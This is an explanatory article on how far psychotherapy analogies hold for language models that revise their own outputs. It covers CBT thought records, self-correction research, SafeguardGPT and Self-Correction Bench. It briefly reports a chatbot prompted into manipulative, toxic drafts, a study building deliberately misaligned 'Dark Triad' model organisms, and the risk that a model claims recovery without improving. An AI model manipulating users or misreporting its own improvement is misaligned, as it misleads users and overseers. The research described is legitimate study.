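# How far psychotherapy analogies hold for AI models that revise their own outputs

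## How cognitive therapy works and how a model revises its own output

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) is a talking therapy that teaches people to identify, test and change unhelpful thoughts and behavior. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do something that looks similar when they write an answer, criticize it and write another. This similarity has led people to use terms from therapy for AI systems. Whether any of what therapists know about correcting thoughts also applies to correcting models depends on how each procedure works.

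### Beck's account of distorted thinking

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed cognitive therapy in the 1960s. According to *The Cognitive Model*, a chapter in an open textbook from Baylor University, he was running free-association sessions as a psychoanalyst when he noticed that thoughts were less unconscious than Freud had supposed. His depressed patients kept reporting thoughts that just came to them. Many of these thoughts were not valid, according to the medical reference work StatPearls (2026), and Beck began to see depression as a disorder of cognition more than of mood.

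Beck used the term "automatic thoughts" for immediate, unpremeditated interpretations of events. StatPearls gives the example of a friend who passes in the hallway without a greeting. Someone who thinks "he hates me" feels upset and avoids the friend next time, while someone who thinks "he is in a hurry" does neither. The event is the same in both cases, so on Beck's account the interpretation produces the feeling, and changing the interpretation can change it.

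Automatic thoughts lie on the surface. Beneath them are intermediate beliefs, which are rules and assumptions such as "I should be excellent at everything I do to be considered adequate". Beneath those are core beliefs, which are global and rigid ideas about oneself and the world, such as "I am inadequate". People form these beliefs over years of experience and then use them to interpret new events.

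A cognitive distortion is a habitual error in that reading. StatPearls lists eleven, among them mind reading (assuming what others think) and catastrophizing (fixing on the worst outcome, however unlikely). The example below involves overgeneralization. Psychology Tools, a publisher of worksheets for therapists, describes it as drawing broad, self-defeating conclusions from isolated incidents, often with words like "always".

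### One thought record, step by step

In CBT, cognitive restructuring means writing down a thought, weighing the evidence and forming a more accurate one. People usually do this on a form called a thought record, such as the NHS's *Thought record*, which has seven prompts. For example, a student who usually passes might use one to examine the thought "I always fail" after getting 42% on a statistics exam.

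The student first writes down only the situation, which is a score of 42% on the statistics exam. The interpretation, "I made a fool of myself", goes further down. *Empowering Psychotherapy with Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and Wang, 2023) draws on discussions with therapists to divide the analysis of a patient's speech into stages, the first of which is this separation of fact from interpretation.

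The student records feelings next, before the thought that supposedly caused them. According to Psychology Tools' *CBT Thought Record*, the usual cue for filling in the form is a sudden change in emotion, so the student has to start from the feeling. The student writes "ashamed, hopeless," notes how strong each feeling is, and then writes the thought, "I always fail."

Two prompts cover the evidence for and against the thought. The evidence for it is that the student failed a quiz in October and has now failed this exam. But the student also passed every course last year, did well in the statistics lab, and missed two weeks of lectures because of illness, all of which count against it. Psychology Tools' *How To Use CBT Thought Records To Change The Way You Feel* compares this to a trial in which the client must act as defence, prosecution and judge.

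The student then writes an alternative thought: "I did badly on this exam after missing two weeks. I usually pass." According to the same guide, the goal is accurate thinking rather than happy thinking. "I will come top next time" would be more cheerful than "I always fail" but no better supported. Finally, the student records their feelings again to see whether they have changed.

A person can do all of this alone, but in therapy a therapist helps, mainly through Socratic questioning, a sequence of questions that leads clients to examine a thought for themselves. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives sample questions, such as whether the client has any concrete evidence for a belief, and describes therapist and client as co-investigators. According to *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral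 therapy* (Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues, 2025), the therapist deliberately withholds the conclusion because the client should arrive at the alternative view unaided, and may then challenge the client to defend it. Therapy also addresses core beliefs, either through the automatic thoughts they drive or directly, late in treatment.

Sometimes the thought turns out to be true. If the student does fail most exams, the therapist works on solving the problem and on what the student concludes from failing, according to the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Model* (2021).

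Argument has limits, so when a thought is a prediction, the therapist can help design a behavioral experiment, in which the client tests the belief by doing something and seeing what happens. The student might predict "I will fail the next quiz however much I study", follow an agreed study plan for a week, take the quiz and compare the mark with the prediction. The mark is new evidence that did not exist when the student filled in the form.

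A thought record is one exercise in a longer course of therapy. StatPearls describes a typical course as an hour-long session each week for 8 to 12 weeks. Sessions open with a mood check and a review of the last homework, and end with new homework. Typical homework includes experiments and further thought records.

### Weights, context and output

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training consists of showing the network large amounts of data and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. After training, developers normally don't change the weights while people use the model.

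The context varies from one use to the next. It is the text the model receives, made up of its instructions, the user's question and the conversation so far. From this context, the model generates its output text a small piece at a time, and each piece is added to the context for the next.

A model can therefore produce a better answer in two different ways, because its weights have changed or because its context has. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the second. The model M receives a question q and a prompt p₀ and returns a response r₀ = M(q, p₀). Each further round k adds the previous response to the prompt, giving pₖ = pₖ₋₁ ∪ rₖ₋₁, and the model answers again with rₖ = M(q, pₖ). M has no subscript because it is the same model in every round, so if a new conversation starts with the original prompt, the original mistake is exactly as likely as it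 was before.

### Three ways a model revises itself

The simplest practice is to prompt a model to revise its own finished answer. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide this process into an initial response, feedback on that response and a refinement that uses the feedback in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* Here, the author is the model that writes the answer and the critic is the model that judges it. Both may be the same model given different instructions.

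In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models answer logic puzzles and word games, then recheck each answer and either keep or change it. For harder reasoning problems, they added a separate critique between these steps. They told the critic to be strict and skeptical, to assume neither that the answer was right nor that it was wrong, and to flag an error only if it could identify a specific one. The critic was not allowed to write a new answer. If it found no errors, it was to output "No errors found", and the answer's author was to keep its original logic. Otherwise, the author received the question, its first attempt and the critique, and tried again.

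The model's weights don't change in any of this. Much of the research concerns whether the feedback comes from the model itself or from outside. In intrinsic self-correction, the same model revises its output with no new information from tools, people or other models. External feedback adds information from outside the model, such as the result of running code, a document from a search engine, a person's comment or another model's review. Kamoi and colleagues also count the answer key, which some experimenters have used to guide revisions but which nobody has in ordinary use. Even the remark "that is wrong" is external feedback if the person making it knows the answer.

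Self-critique training changes the model's weights. A model produces critiques, revisions or verdicts on its own answers, and developers use them as training material. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) classifies these methods as "self-training" and lists examples for dialogue, question answering and translation. In the supervised version, developers train the model to reproduce the improved answers. In the reinforcement learning version, they turn the verdicts into a score, called the reward, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. The feedback comes from a model, but people write the instructions it uses to judge.

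It can be unclear whether a model is judging its own output or another model's. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, which then scored answers from the new model, R1. V3 and R1 were both developed from the same base model, so the judge was closely related to the model it helped train.

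The third practice produces what developers call reasoning models, which write out long working, often with checks, before they answer. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses DeepSeek's model to explain the method. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with its working followed by a final answer. A simple rule then rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer (judged against the known solution or, for code, by running tests) and for keeping to the required format, but not for the quality of its working.

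The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format, and the 4 that reach the right answer score 1 while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then shifts the weights to make text like the correct attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

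Because the advantage applies to the whole attempt, training reinforces any reasoning habit that tends to precede correct answers, and rechecking was apparently one of these. Partway through training, DeepSeek saw a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait". In one example, the model was squaring both sides of an equation when it broke off, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the start. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), another study of the model, found that "alternatively" often marks the same kind of change of course.

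A reasoning model thus gets external feedback, from an answer key or a test suite, during training, while its weights are changing. When someone later uses the model, its weights don't change, and it checks its work without outside information unless it has tools.

### A bad grade and a wrong product

We can compare the earlier student with a model that makes a mistake multiplying 17 by 24 and is then told to check its work.

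| Step | Student | Model | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 42% on a statistics exam | A user asks for 17 × 24 | Yes |
| Feeling | Ashamed, hopeless | The procedure records none | No |
| First thought or answer | "I always fail" | 340 + 58 = 398 | Yes |
| Evidence for | A failed quiz, this exam | 17 × 20 is 340, and 340 + 58 is 398 | Yes |
| Evidence against | Passed every course last year | 17 × 4 is 68, not 58 | Yes |
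| Alternative | "I did badly this time. I usually pass" | 340 + 68 = 408 | Yes |
| Feeling afterwards | Less ashamed | The procedure records none | No |
| Underlying belief | "I am inadequate" | No step looks for one | No |
| Behavioral experiment | Studies, sits the next quiz, compares | A calculator returns 408 | Only with external feedback |
| Homework | Further records between sessions | None | Not without training |
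| Questioner | The therapist | The critic | Yes, though author and critic may be one model |

Some differences do not fit in the table. The student fills in the form because of a drop in mood, whereas the model checks its answer because it receives an instruction, which a program can send after every answer, right or wrong. Separating fact from interpretation also does not apply to the sum. The student can separate the fact "42%" from the interpretation "I always fail", but each line of the model's working is a claim that arithmetic can settle.

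The questioner's row also does not show one difference. In the three-step prompts of Stav and colleagues, the critic points out the problem and leaves the new answer to the other party, as a therapist does. But a therapist is a second person with a separate memory and training, while an intrinsic critic has the same weights as the author and reads the author's text.

The student brings last week's homework record to the next session. The model's 408 stays in the context until the conversation ends. A later conversation starts without it unless the software saves it in a note and adds that note to the new context.

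The same mistake would play out differently under the other two practices. In self-critique training, developers would combine the corrected calculation with thousands of other revisions and use the whole set to adjust the model's weights. A reasoning model might write 58, then "wait", redo 17 × 4 without being asked, and give the user 408 as its first answer.

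## Who compares the two, and what the comparison must show

A thought record and a model's second attempt at a sum share many steps. Some researchers and clinicians conclude that therapy could be used to correct AI systems, or at least to describe what goes wrong in them. In the most literal proposal, a chatbot has its own therapist.

### SafeguardGPT

*Towards Healthy AI* (Lin, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2024) proposes SafeguardGPT, a system with four roles. A chatbot talks to a user. Before the user sees a reply, a therapist reads the draft and discusses it with the chatbot, over several rounds if necessary. The chatbot then revises the draft and sends it. Afterwards, a critic reads the conversation and scores it. A human moderator can pause the session and question the chatbot, but the system can run without one.

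Lin and colleagues demonstrated their approach with four instances of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), each prompted to play a different role. ChatGPT already had safeguards against toxic replies, so they prompted the chatbot to be "a little narcissistic". Its first draft was toxic. The therapist talked with it about its difficulties with perspective-taking and with other people's needs. The moderator then asked the chatbot how it felt about the session and whether it needed to continue. The chatbot replied that it had learned enough, and it wrote a more thoughtful answer for the user.

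The critic then compared the conversation with and without therapy, on scales from 0 to 100. With therapy, the score for manipulation fell from 70 to 0, for gaslighting from 50 to 0 and for narcissism from 90 to 0.

This is evidence that the parts work together, and that comments from one instance of a model can lead another to turn a rude draft into a polite one, but it is very weak evidence for therapy. The test used only one conversation, and a model's output varies from run to run. It also lacked a comparison with a chatbot simply told to "rewrite this more kindly", which might have done as well. The critic and the chatbot were the same model, so they may have shared faults of judgment, and no human rater checked the critic's scores.

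The origin of the narcissism also matters, because Lin and colleagues created it with a prompt and could have removed it by deleting the prompt. The therapy did not change the model's weights, so a new conversation with the same prompt would start with the same narcissism. Lin and colleagues suggest using the critic's and moderator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would change the weights, but they did not try it.

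The paper also warns against taking the idea too literally. It says that personifying AI can lead to unrealistic expectations and overreliance, and that a chatbot's empathy is "only performative". Its stated goal is a technical method for tuning models. But it sometimes takes the idea literally itself, suggesting that therapy can help chatbots develop empathy and that chatbots may suffer from anxiety. It concedes that chatbots may have less capacity for introspection than people, which would limit what therapy could do.

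### Catalogs of machine disorders

Other proposals start with diagnosis. In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami (2025) describe 32 AI dysfunctions in the style of a psychiatric manual. They use "Synthetic Confabulation" for what most people call hallucination, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods. A model with "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" gets stuck in needless loops of reasoning. They call the framework "unequivocally analogical, not literal".

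Their treatment program, "therapeutic robopsychological alignment", aims for good behavior that lasts because the system has in some computational sense internalized it. They match five kinds of psychotherapy with techniques for AI. They pair CBT with spotting contradictions in a model's written reasoning, rewarding corrected outputs, and fine-tuning (further training) on corrected reasoning. They pair motivational interviewing, which draws out a client's own reasons to change, with Socratic prompting about gaps between the model's stated values and its behavior.

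Developers already used several of these techniques under other names. The analogy adds predictions about which remedy suits which fault, but Watson and Hessami leave those for future research to test. Their pilot study tested only the labels. Twelve colleagues read 20 short accounts of AI failures and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, they picked the most popular diagnosis for an account 83.8% of the time. Twelve people choosing at random would do so nearly half the time, so the labels clearly meant something to the colleagues.

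But people can agree on a label without knowing the cause or the cure. One of the 20 accounts concerned a 2023 bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The catalog lists this disorder as "Cross-Session Context Shunting" and gives its cause as an implementation bug. The remedy is to repair the software around the model, and therapy for the model would not help.

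*M-CARE* (2026), which adapts clinical case reports to AI models, classifies problems by cause because problems that look alike can need different treatments. It cites the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham, who grouped fevers by their timing, although malaria and typhoid can produce the same pattern of fever and need different treatments. *M-CARE* separates problems in a model's "Shell", for which a better prompt may be enough, from problems in its "Core", which may require retraining. *Machine Psychoanalysis*, an essay on the American Psychoanalytic Association's website, similarly separates passing states, persistent traits that call for changes to the training data, and faults of architecture. The narcissism in SafeguardGPT was a Shell problem, so we learn little about faults in the weights from curing it.

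In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) applies the idea to robots that learn from experience. Howard expects them to develop lasting, phobia-like habits of avoidance, and regards these as traces of strategies that once worked. Beck describes core beliefs as forming in much the same way.

### CBT as a prompt

*My Newest Patient Cannot Blink* (2025) is a preprint on the research archive Zenodo by an author at an asset management firm. It proposes adding a five-step CBT loop to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The model has to:

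1. state its immediate answer, as the "automatic thought";
2. list two ways in which the answer could be wrong;
3. rewrite the answer, marking what is uncertain;
4. reconsider the question with those uncertainties in view, as a "behavioural experiment";
5. optionally, reflect briefly on its thought process.

The preprint recommends the loop as a cheap defense against confabulation that works with any model. Its abstract reports no test of this.

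The steps also differ from CBT in ways that could matter. Unlike a real behavioral experiment, step 4 produces no new evidence, because the model only rereads what it has already written. In a thought record, the patient lists evidence on both sides, whereas in the loop the model must name two possible faults even when its answer is right, such as 408 for 17 × 24. Stav and colleagues avoided this by letting their critic report that it had found no errors. Step 3 may be the most useful, since a user who sees that a claim is uncertain can check it even if the model can't correct it.

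### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an assessment by an outside psychiatrist. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, a different tradition from CBT that looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts behind behavior. The psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early version of the model, in blocks of four to six hours. Each block had its own context, and nothing carried over to the next.

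The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with good impulse control, exaggerated worry and compulsive compliance. The model's main concerns were aloneness and discontinuity, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. Anthropic says the psychiatrist used psychodynamic concepts to interpret the sessions, but not as evidence that the model's underlying processes are the same as a person's.

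The same document contains another possible explanation for at least one of these findings. The model may have expressed uncertainty about its identity because it was trained to. When Anthropic traced the model's statements of uncertainty about its own experience back to its training data, it often found material about Claude's character. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed the model, found that its beliefs about itself closely matched the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

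The psychiatrist also wrote a repeatable test with 400 emotionally charged prompts designed to provoke psychological defenses, such as denial or rationalization, and 75 control prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the responses and found a defense in 2% of Mythos Preview's, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15% for the older Claude Opus 4. Here too, the judge was a model from the same family, and a lower score could mean only that newer models have learned what a well-adjusted answer looks like.

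The assessment, which Anthropic calls exploratory, was not meant as treatment, but it led to predictions. One is that the model will probably evaluate its own behavior and reasoning accurately even when facing internal conflicts. Researchers can test that without deciding whether "neurotic" is the right word.

### When an analogy supports a prediction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy starts with two things that are alike in known respects and concludes that a further feature of the first plausibly belongs to the second too. Here, the first is cognitive therapy, the second is a model revising its output, and the further feature is that examining a thought leads to a more accurate one.

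The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns and, building on work by John Maynard Keynes, sorted their contents into three groups:

- The positive analogy is what the two sides are known to share. Both the student and the model produce a first answer, look for evidence against it and write another.
- The negative analogy is where they are known to differ. The student remembers last week's session, and the model starts a new conversation without it.
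- The neutral analogy is everything true of the first side that nobody has yet established or ruled out for the second. It includes whether a model's account of its reasoning is accurate enough to work with.

Counting the entries in each group doesn't settle whether the analogy is good. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid, which worked well in many respects. They later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Hesse held that this one difference made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

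The philosopher Paul Bartha argues that which differences are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. He sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the predicted feature in the familiar case. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the other case, with no critical difference to block it.

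His example comes from geometry. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge this suggestion, we list what the proof for rectangles relies on and ask whether any of it is known to fail in three dimensions, ignoring other differences between rectangles and boxes.

CBT offers an account, though not a proof, of why the thought record works. The student already knew about last year's passes, but the thought "I always fail" left them out. The student writes them down on the form, the therapist asks questions the student wouldn't have asked, and homework makes the exercise a habit. If models lack any of these things, the prediction is less likely to hold. The absence of feelings may matter less, since on Beck's account the feeling comes from the interpretation, and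 a model could correct a sum without having felt bad about it.

The analogy is also weak on the human side. A thought record ends by checking whether the person's feelings have changed, whereas developers want a model's revisions to be accurate. Therapists do aim for accurate thinking, but a client's relief does not show that the new thought is true.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that general conditions like Bartha's can work. He holds that each analogy depends on particular facts about the case and that the search for a universal scheme should stop. Bartha responds to him in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). For therapy and AI, both views require finding out whether certain things are true of models.

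### Six premises

The case for treating self-correction as a kind of cognitive therapy rests on six claims.

1. **The model already has the knowledge to see its error.** The student knew about the earlier passes. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle may never have learned the right one, and then reflection has nothing to work with.
2. **Looking again brings that knowledge to bear.** A second look could also miss the error, or replace a right answer with a wrong one.
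3. **The critic can see what the author missed.** A critic with the author's weights may accept the same mistakes.
4. **The model's report of its reasoning is usable.** Therapists work largely from what clients tell them. If a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect what produced its answer, correcting the reasoning may leave the cause in place.
5. **The model revises because of evidence.** Clients sometimes agree with a therapist to be agreeable. A model might likewise drop a correct answer just because someone questioned it.
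6. **The change lasts.** Clients are supposed to keep using what they learned after therapy ends. A model's correction may not outlast the conversation.

Not every use needs all six. Someone who wants one better answer today doesn't need the change to last. If a model can't detect its own mistake, a calculator that returns 408 can make up for that. DeepSeek's training method didn't depend on accurate reports, because it didn't assess the quality of the working. But Watson and Hessami hope for a system that recognizes its own errors, corrects them and "heals", which would require nearly everything on the list.

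Extending the analogy to distress requires a further claim. In the example of the friend in the hallway, feeling upset leads to avoidance. The equivalent claim for AI is that some internal state works like distress and makes a model behave badly, so that reducing the state improves the behavior. All six premises could be true of a model with no such state, and a model with such a state could still be very bad at correcting itself. Anthropic's system card reports distress-like signals in Mythos Preview, but the claim that such a state causes bad behavior needs its own evidence.

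### Hypotheses and patients

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) ask whether experiments on AI can teach psychiatrists about people. This is the reverse of the question here, but much of their standard of evidence still applies. They first ask for a comparison with an identical copy of the model that did not have the same experience. For SafeguardGPT, this could be a chatbot with the same narcissistic prompt that rewrites its draft without consulting a therapist.

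They also ask researchers to rule out other explanations, above all that the model is continuing a familiar kind of text. Models' training data includes clinical textbooks and first-person accounts of treatment, and a story in which a narcissist talks to a wise therapist has a predictable ending. Schulz and Scheuber suggest having other models predict an experiment's result from its materials alone. They tried this on a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader. The study's results are therefore consistent with either an anxiety-like state or a continuation of the text. Of the 43 studies Schulz and Scheuber audited, none that used a model trained on text had run a test that excluded this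 explanation.

A developer who only wants fewer mistakes may not care whether anything in the model resembles a recovering patient, because a therapy-style prompt that makes the model more accurate is useful either way. But the model may talk as if it has recovered without improving, as SafeguardGPT's chatbot might have done when it reported that it had learned enough. Tests with checkable answers, such as multiplying 17 by 24, are less vulnerable to this because a model can't get the answer by imitating stories about therapy.

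Therapy can be a good source of hypotheses even if models have no minds to treat. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) uses three traits from research on antisocial people (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) as a guide for deliberately building models that misbehave, so that researchers can study how the misbehavior arises. Lin and colleagues, Watson and Hessami, and the APsA essay do not claim that AI systems are sentient. The analogy only has to make a hypothesis worth testing. Claiming that a model has a mind in need of treatment would require evidence about its inner life, which better answers after revision would not provide.

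An analogy can mislead even when it is used only to suggest hypotheses. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and they searched the spectrum for the patterns this implied. Quantum theory later gave a different explanation. The spectral lines stayed the same whatever those physicists expected, but a language model given a patient's role and a therapist's questions may well answer like a patient even if the analogy is wrong.

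## Mistakes a model can correct in others but not in itself

A student's thought "I always fail" is a distortion, because the student could see the error by looking at familiar facts differently. If the same student has never learned what a standard deviation is, the problem is ignorance, and the student needs a lesson because questioning will not teach them the definition.

Three examples show how the distinction applies to models:

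- A model says that 1 + 1 is 3. Nearly every chatbot can do this sum, so the slip is probably a distortion.
- A model never learned the date of a battle and gives a wrong one. This is ignorance, and the model needs a search engine.
- A model reads an irrelevant number before estimating a quantity, and its estimate moves toward that number. This is anchoring, a bias that people also have. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), it can happen even when the model knows the right answer, which would make it a distortion.

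A wrong answer alone often doesn't tell us whether a model lacks the knowledge to correct it or has the knowledge but didn't use it. With a client, therapists can get a better idea by asking, "What would you tell a friend who had this thought?" A client who sees at once what is wrong with the friend's reasoning already had the knowledge. Researchers can try something similar with a model by presenting its mistake as someone else's.

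### One mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this on 14 open-source non-reasoning models. Chatbot software divides a conversation into turns and labels each one as the user's or the model's. In one version, the user asked for 1 + 1, Tsui wrote "The answer is 3" into the model's turn as if the model had just produced it, and the model continued from there. In the other version, Tsui put the same words at the end of the user's message, and the model replied in a new turn.

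In Tsui's illustration, the model did not correct the mistake when it appeared in the model's own turn, but when it appeared in the user's message, the model replied that it was wrong and that the answer was 2.

Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. Claude Sonnet 4 got 99.7% of simple questions right when the error was in the user's message, but only 42.7% when it was in its own turn. Its blind spot on these questions was 1 − 0.427/0.997 = 0.572, or 57.2%. A model would score 0 if it did equally well in both versions and 1 if it corrected only the user's errors. If a model can't correct the error in either place, Tsui sets the score to 0, since the model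 may lack the knowledge to correct it.

The benchmark has 286 simple slips, 1,313 school-level word problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models had really made. The 14 models had these average accuracies:

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slips | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
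| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, but models varied widely. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the simple slips in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with reasoning mode switched off, corrected 0.4%. Tsui also found a gap in tests of logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects.

So the simple slips were mostly distortions. Failures on the harder problems had more mixed causes. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 18.1% of those problems even when the error was in the user's message, so ignorance may explain most of its failures there.

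### Why "Wait" helps

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers teach chatbots to converse by training them on large collections of example answers, and people tend to prefer polished answers without false starts. A model trained only on polished answers gets little practice at starting a correction. In five collections for non-reasoning models, the median example contained no correction markers (words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm"). In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

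Tsui therefore added the word "Wait" after the planted mistake and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without changing the weights. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% scored by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less.

The word "Wait" contains no information about the right answer, so these results are good evidence that the models already had the knowledge they needed. But every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same word would make a model abandon a right answer. That rate matters to anyone who wants to add the word routinely.

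Tsui also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 samples of reasoning that included errors and corrections, which reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the samples came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it seems to have learned to correct errors in general. On the word problems, its accuracy after errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but its accuracy after errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Both changes narrow the gap between the two accuracies, so some of the reduction in the blind spot came from the model doing worse after errors in the user's message.

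In a third experiment, Tsui changed the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Tsui first recorded the activations at the end of the planted error, once with the error in the model's turn and once in the user's. The average difference gives a direction that represents whose turn it is. Tsui then subtracted a multiple of this direction from the activations while the model processed an error in its own turn, which made them more like those for a user's error.

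Subtracting a direction that Tsui had calculated from the word problems alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on them from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 1.9%. Tsui's direction also worked on the other two sets of problems. When Tsui subtracted more of it, the model sometimes produced the marker that opens a new turn before making its correction, as if it were replying to someone else's message.

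Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learn early in training that a reconsideration usually follows such words, but leaves this for future work.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Some had a negative one, meaning they did better when the error was in their own turn. One of these, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, got 91.6% of the word problems right after errors in its own turn and 88.9% after errors in the user's. This fits Tsui's explanation, because reasoning models get plenty of practice at correcting themselves. The 64.5% average therefore applies to non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 and is a poor guide to models that reason before they answer.

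### Planted errors and natural ones

Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure comes from planted errors and is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. A capable model would hardly ever say that 1 + 1 is 3 unless the error was planted.

To study natural errors, Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected on math and factual questions. Tsui then showed each model its own mistakes as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test.

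The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these errors but had not used it. The other errors could reflect ignorance, or the models might have caught them with a different prompt, so Tsui treats the range as a minimum. Even so, the range is discouraging for anyone who hopes to treat most of a model's errors as distortions. Natural errors probably cluster where a model's knowledge is weakest, and presenting them as someone else's doesn't add knowledge. The share could differ in larger models, which Tsui did not test this way.

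Some evidence suggests that non-reasoning models correct themselves better than Tsui's averages imply. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the start of a solution. Another model then altered it, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or a multiplication sign to a division sign, and the original model continued without any prompt to check.

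On school-level word problems, Llama 3.3 70B reached the right answer 43.1% of the time after a mistake was inserted into its work, compared with 96.4% when its work was left unaltered. Sometimes it pointed out the mistake, and sometimes it carried on with the right number without mentioning it. The reasoning model R1 recovered 89.3% of the time, and the smallest model, Command R7B, 10.8%.

These results contradict the claim that non-reasoning models can't correct themselves, but the models could still have a blind spot, because Silver and colleagues never put the same errors in a user's message for comparison. The results are also not far from Tsui's figures. In Tsui's test, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 27.5% of the errors in its own turn on problems from the same collection.

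### Is the label to blame?

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) argues that models' failure to flag their own errors is largely an artifact of the labels in the chat template. These labels mark each part of a conversation as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the developer's instructions.

Researchers planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's written reasoning and kept the problems on which the model failed to reject it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions, they first repeated the claim verbatim but labeled it as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each, and counted how often the model explicitly said the claim was wrong.

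Relabeling significantly increased explicit corrections in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 16.7% of the false claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning and 70.0% when they also appeared as a stored memory. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3%, so repetition does not explain the increase.

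A general warning in the prompt that previous thoughts might contain errors did not help either, and Qwen rejected only 3.3% of the claims. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs the claim set apart as something it can name and reject. A thought record also sets one thought apart, unlike advice to distrust everything one thinks.

However, relabeling did not significantly improve the final answers. With the claim only in its own reasoning, Qwen reached the right answer 76.7% of the time, usually by redoing the calculation without mentioning the mistake. When the claim was relabeled as a memory, it was right 80.0% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same change raised explicit corrections from 0% to 86.7%, but correct answers fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, which could be due to chance.

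The label therefore clearly affects whether a model points out its mistake, which helps anyone checking the work. The label's effect on accuracy is less certain. Tsui found a large gap in final answers, but those models weren't told to check anything, whereas every model in this experiment was.

### Biases a model can describe

Models can often describe biases that affect them. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT-4o could explain omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction, and could recognize it in its own answers. Biases that a model can describe seem like good candidates for CBT-style correction, but the evidence is mixed, and anchoring is one of the harder cases.

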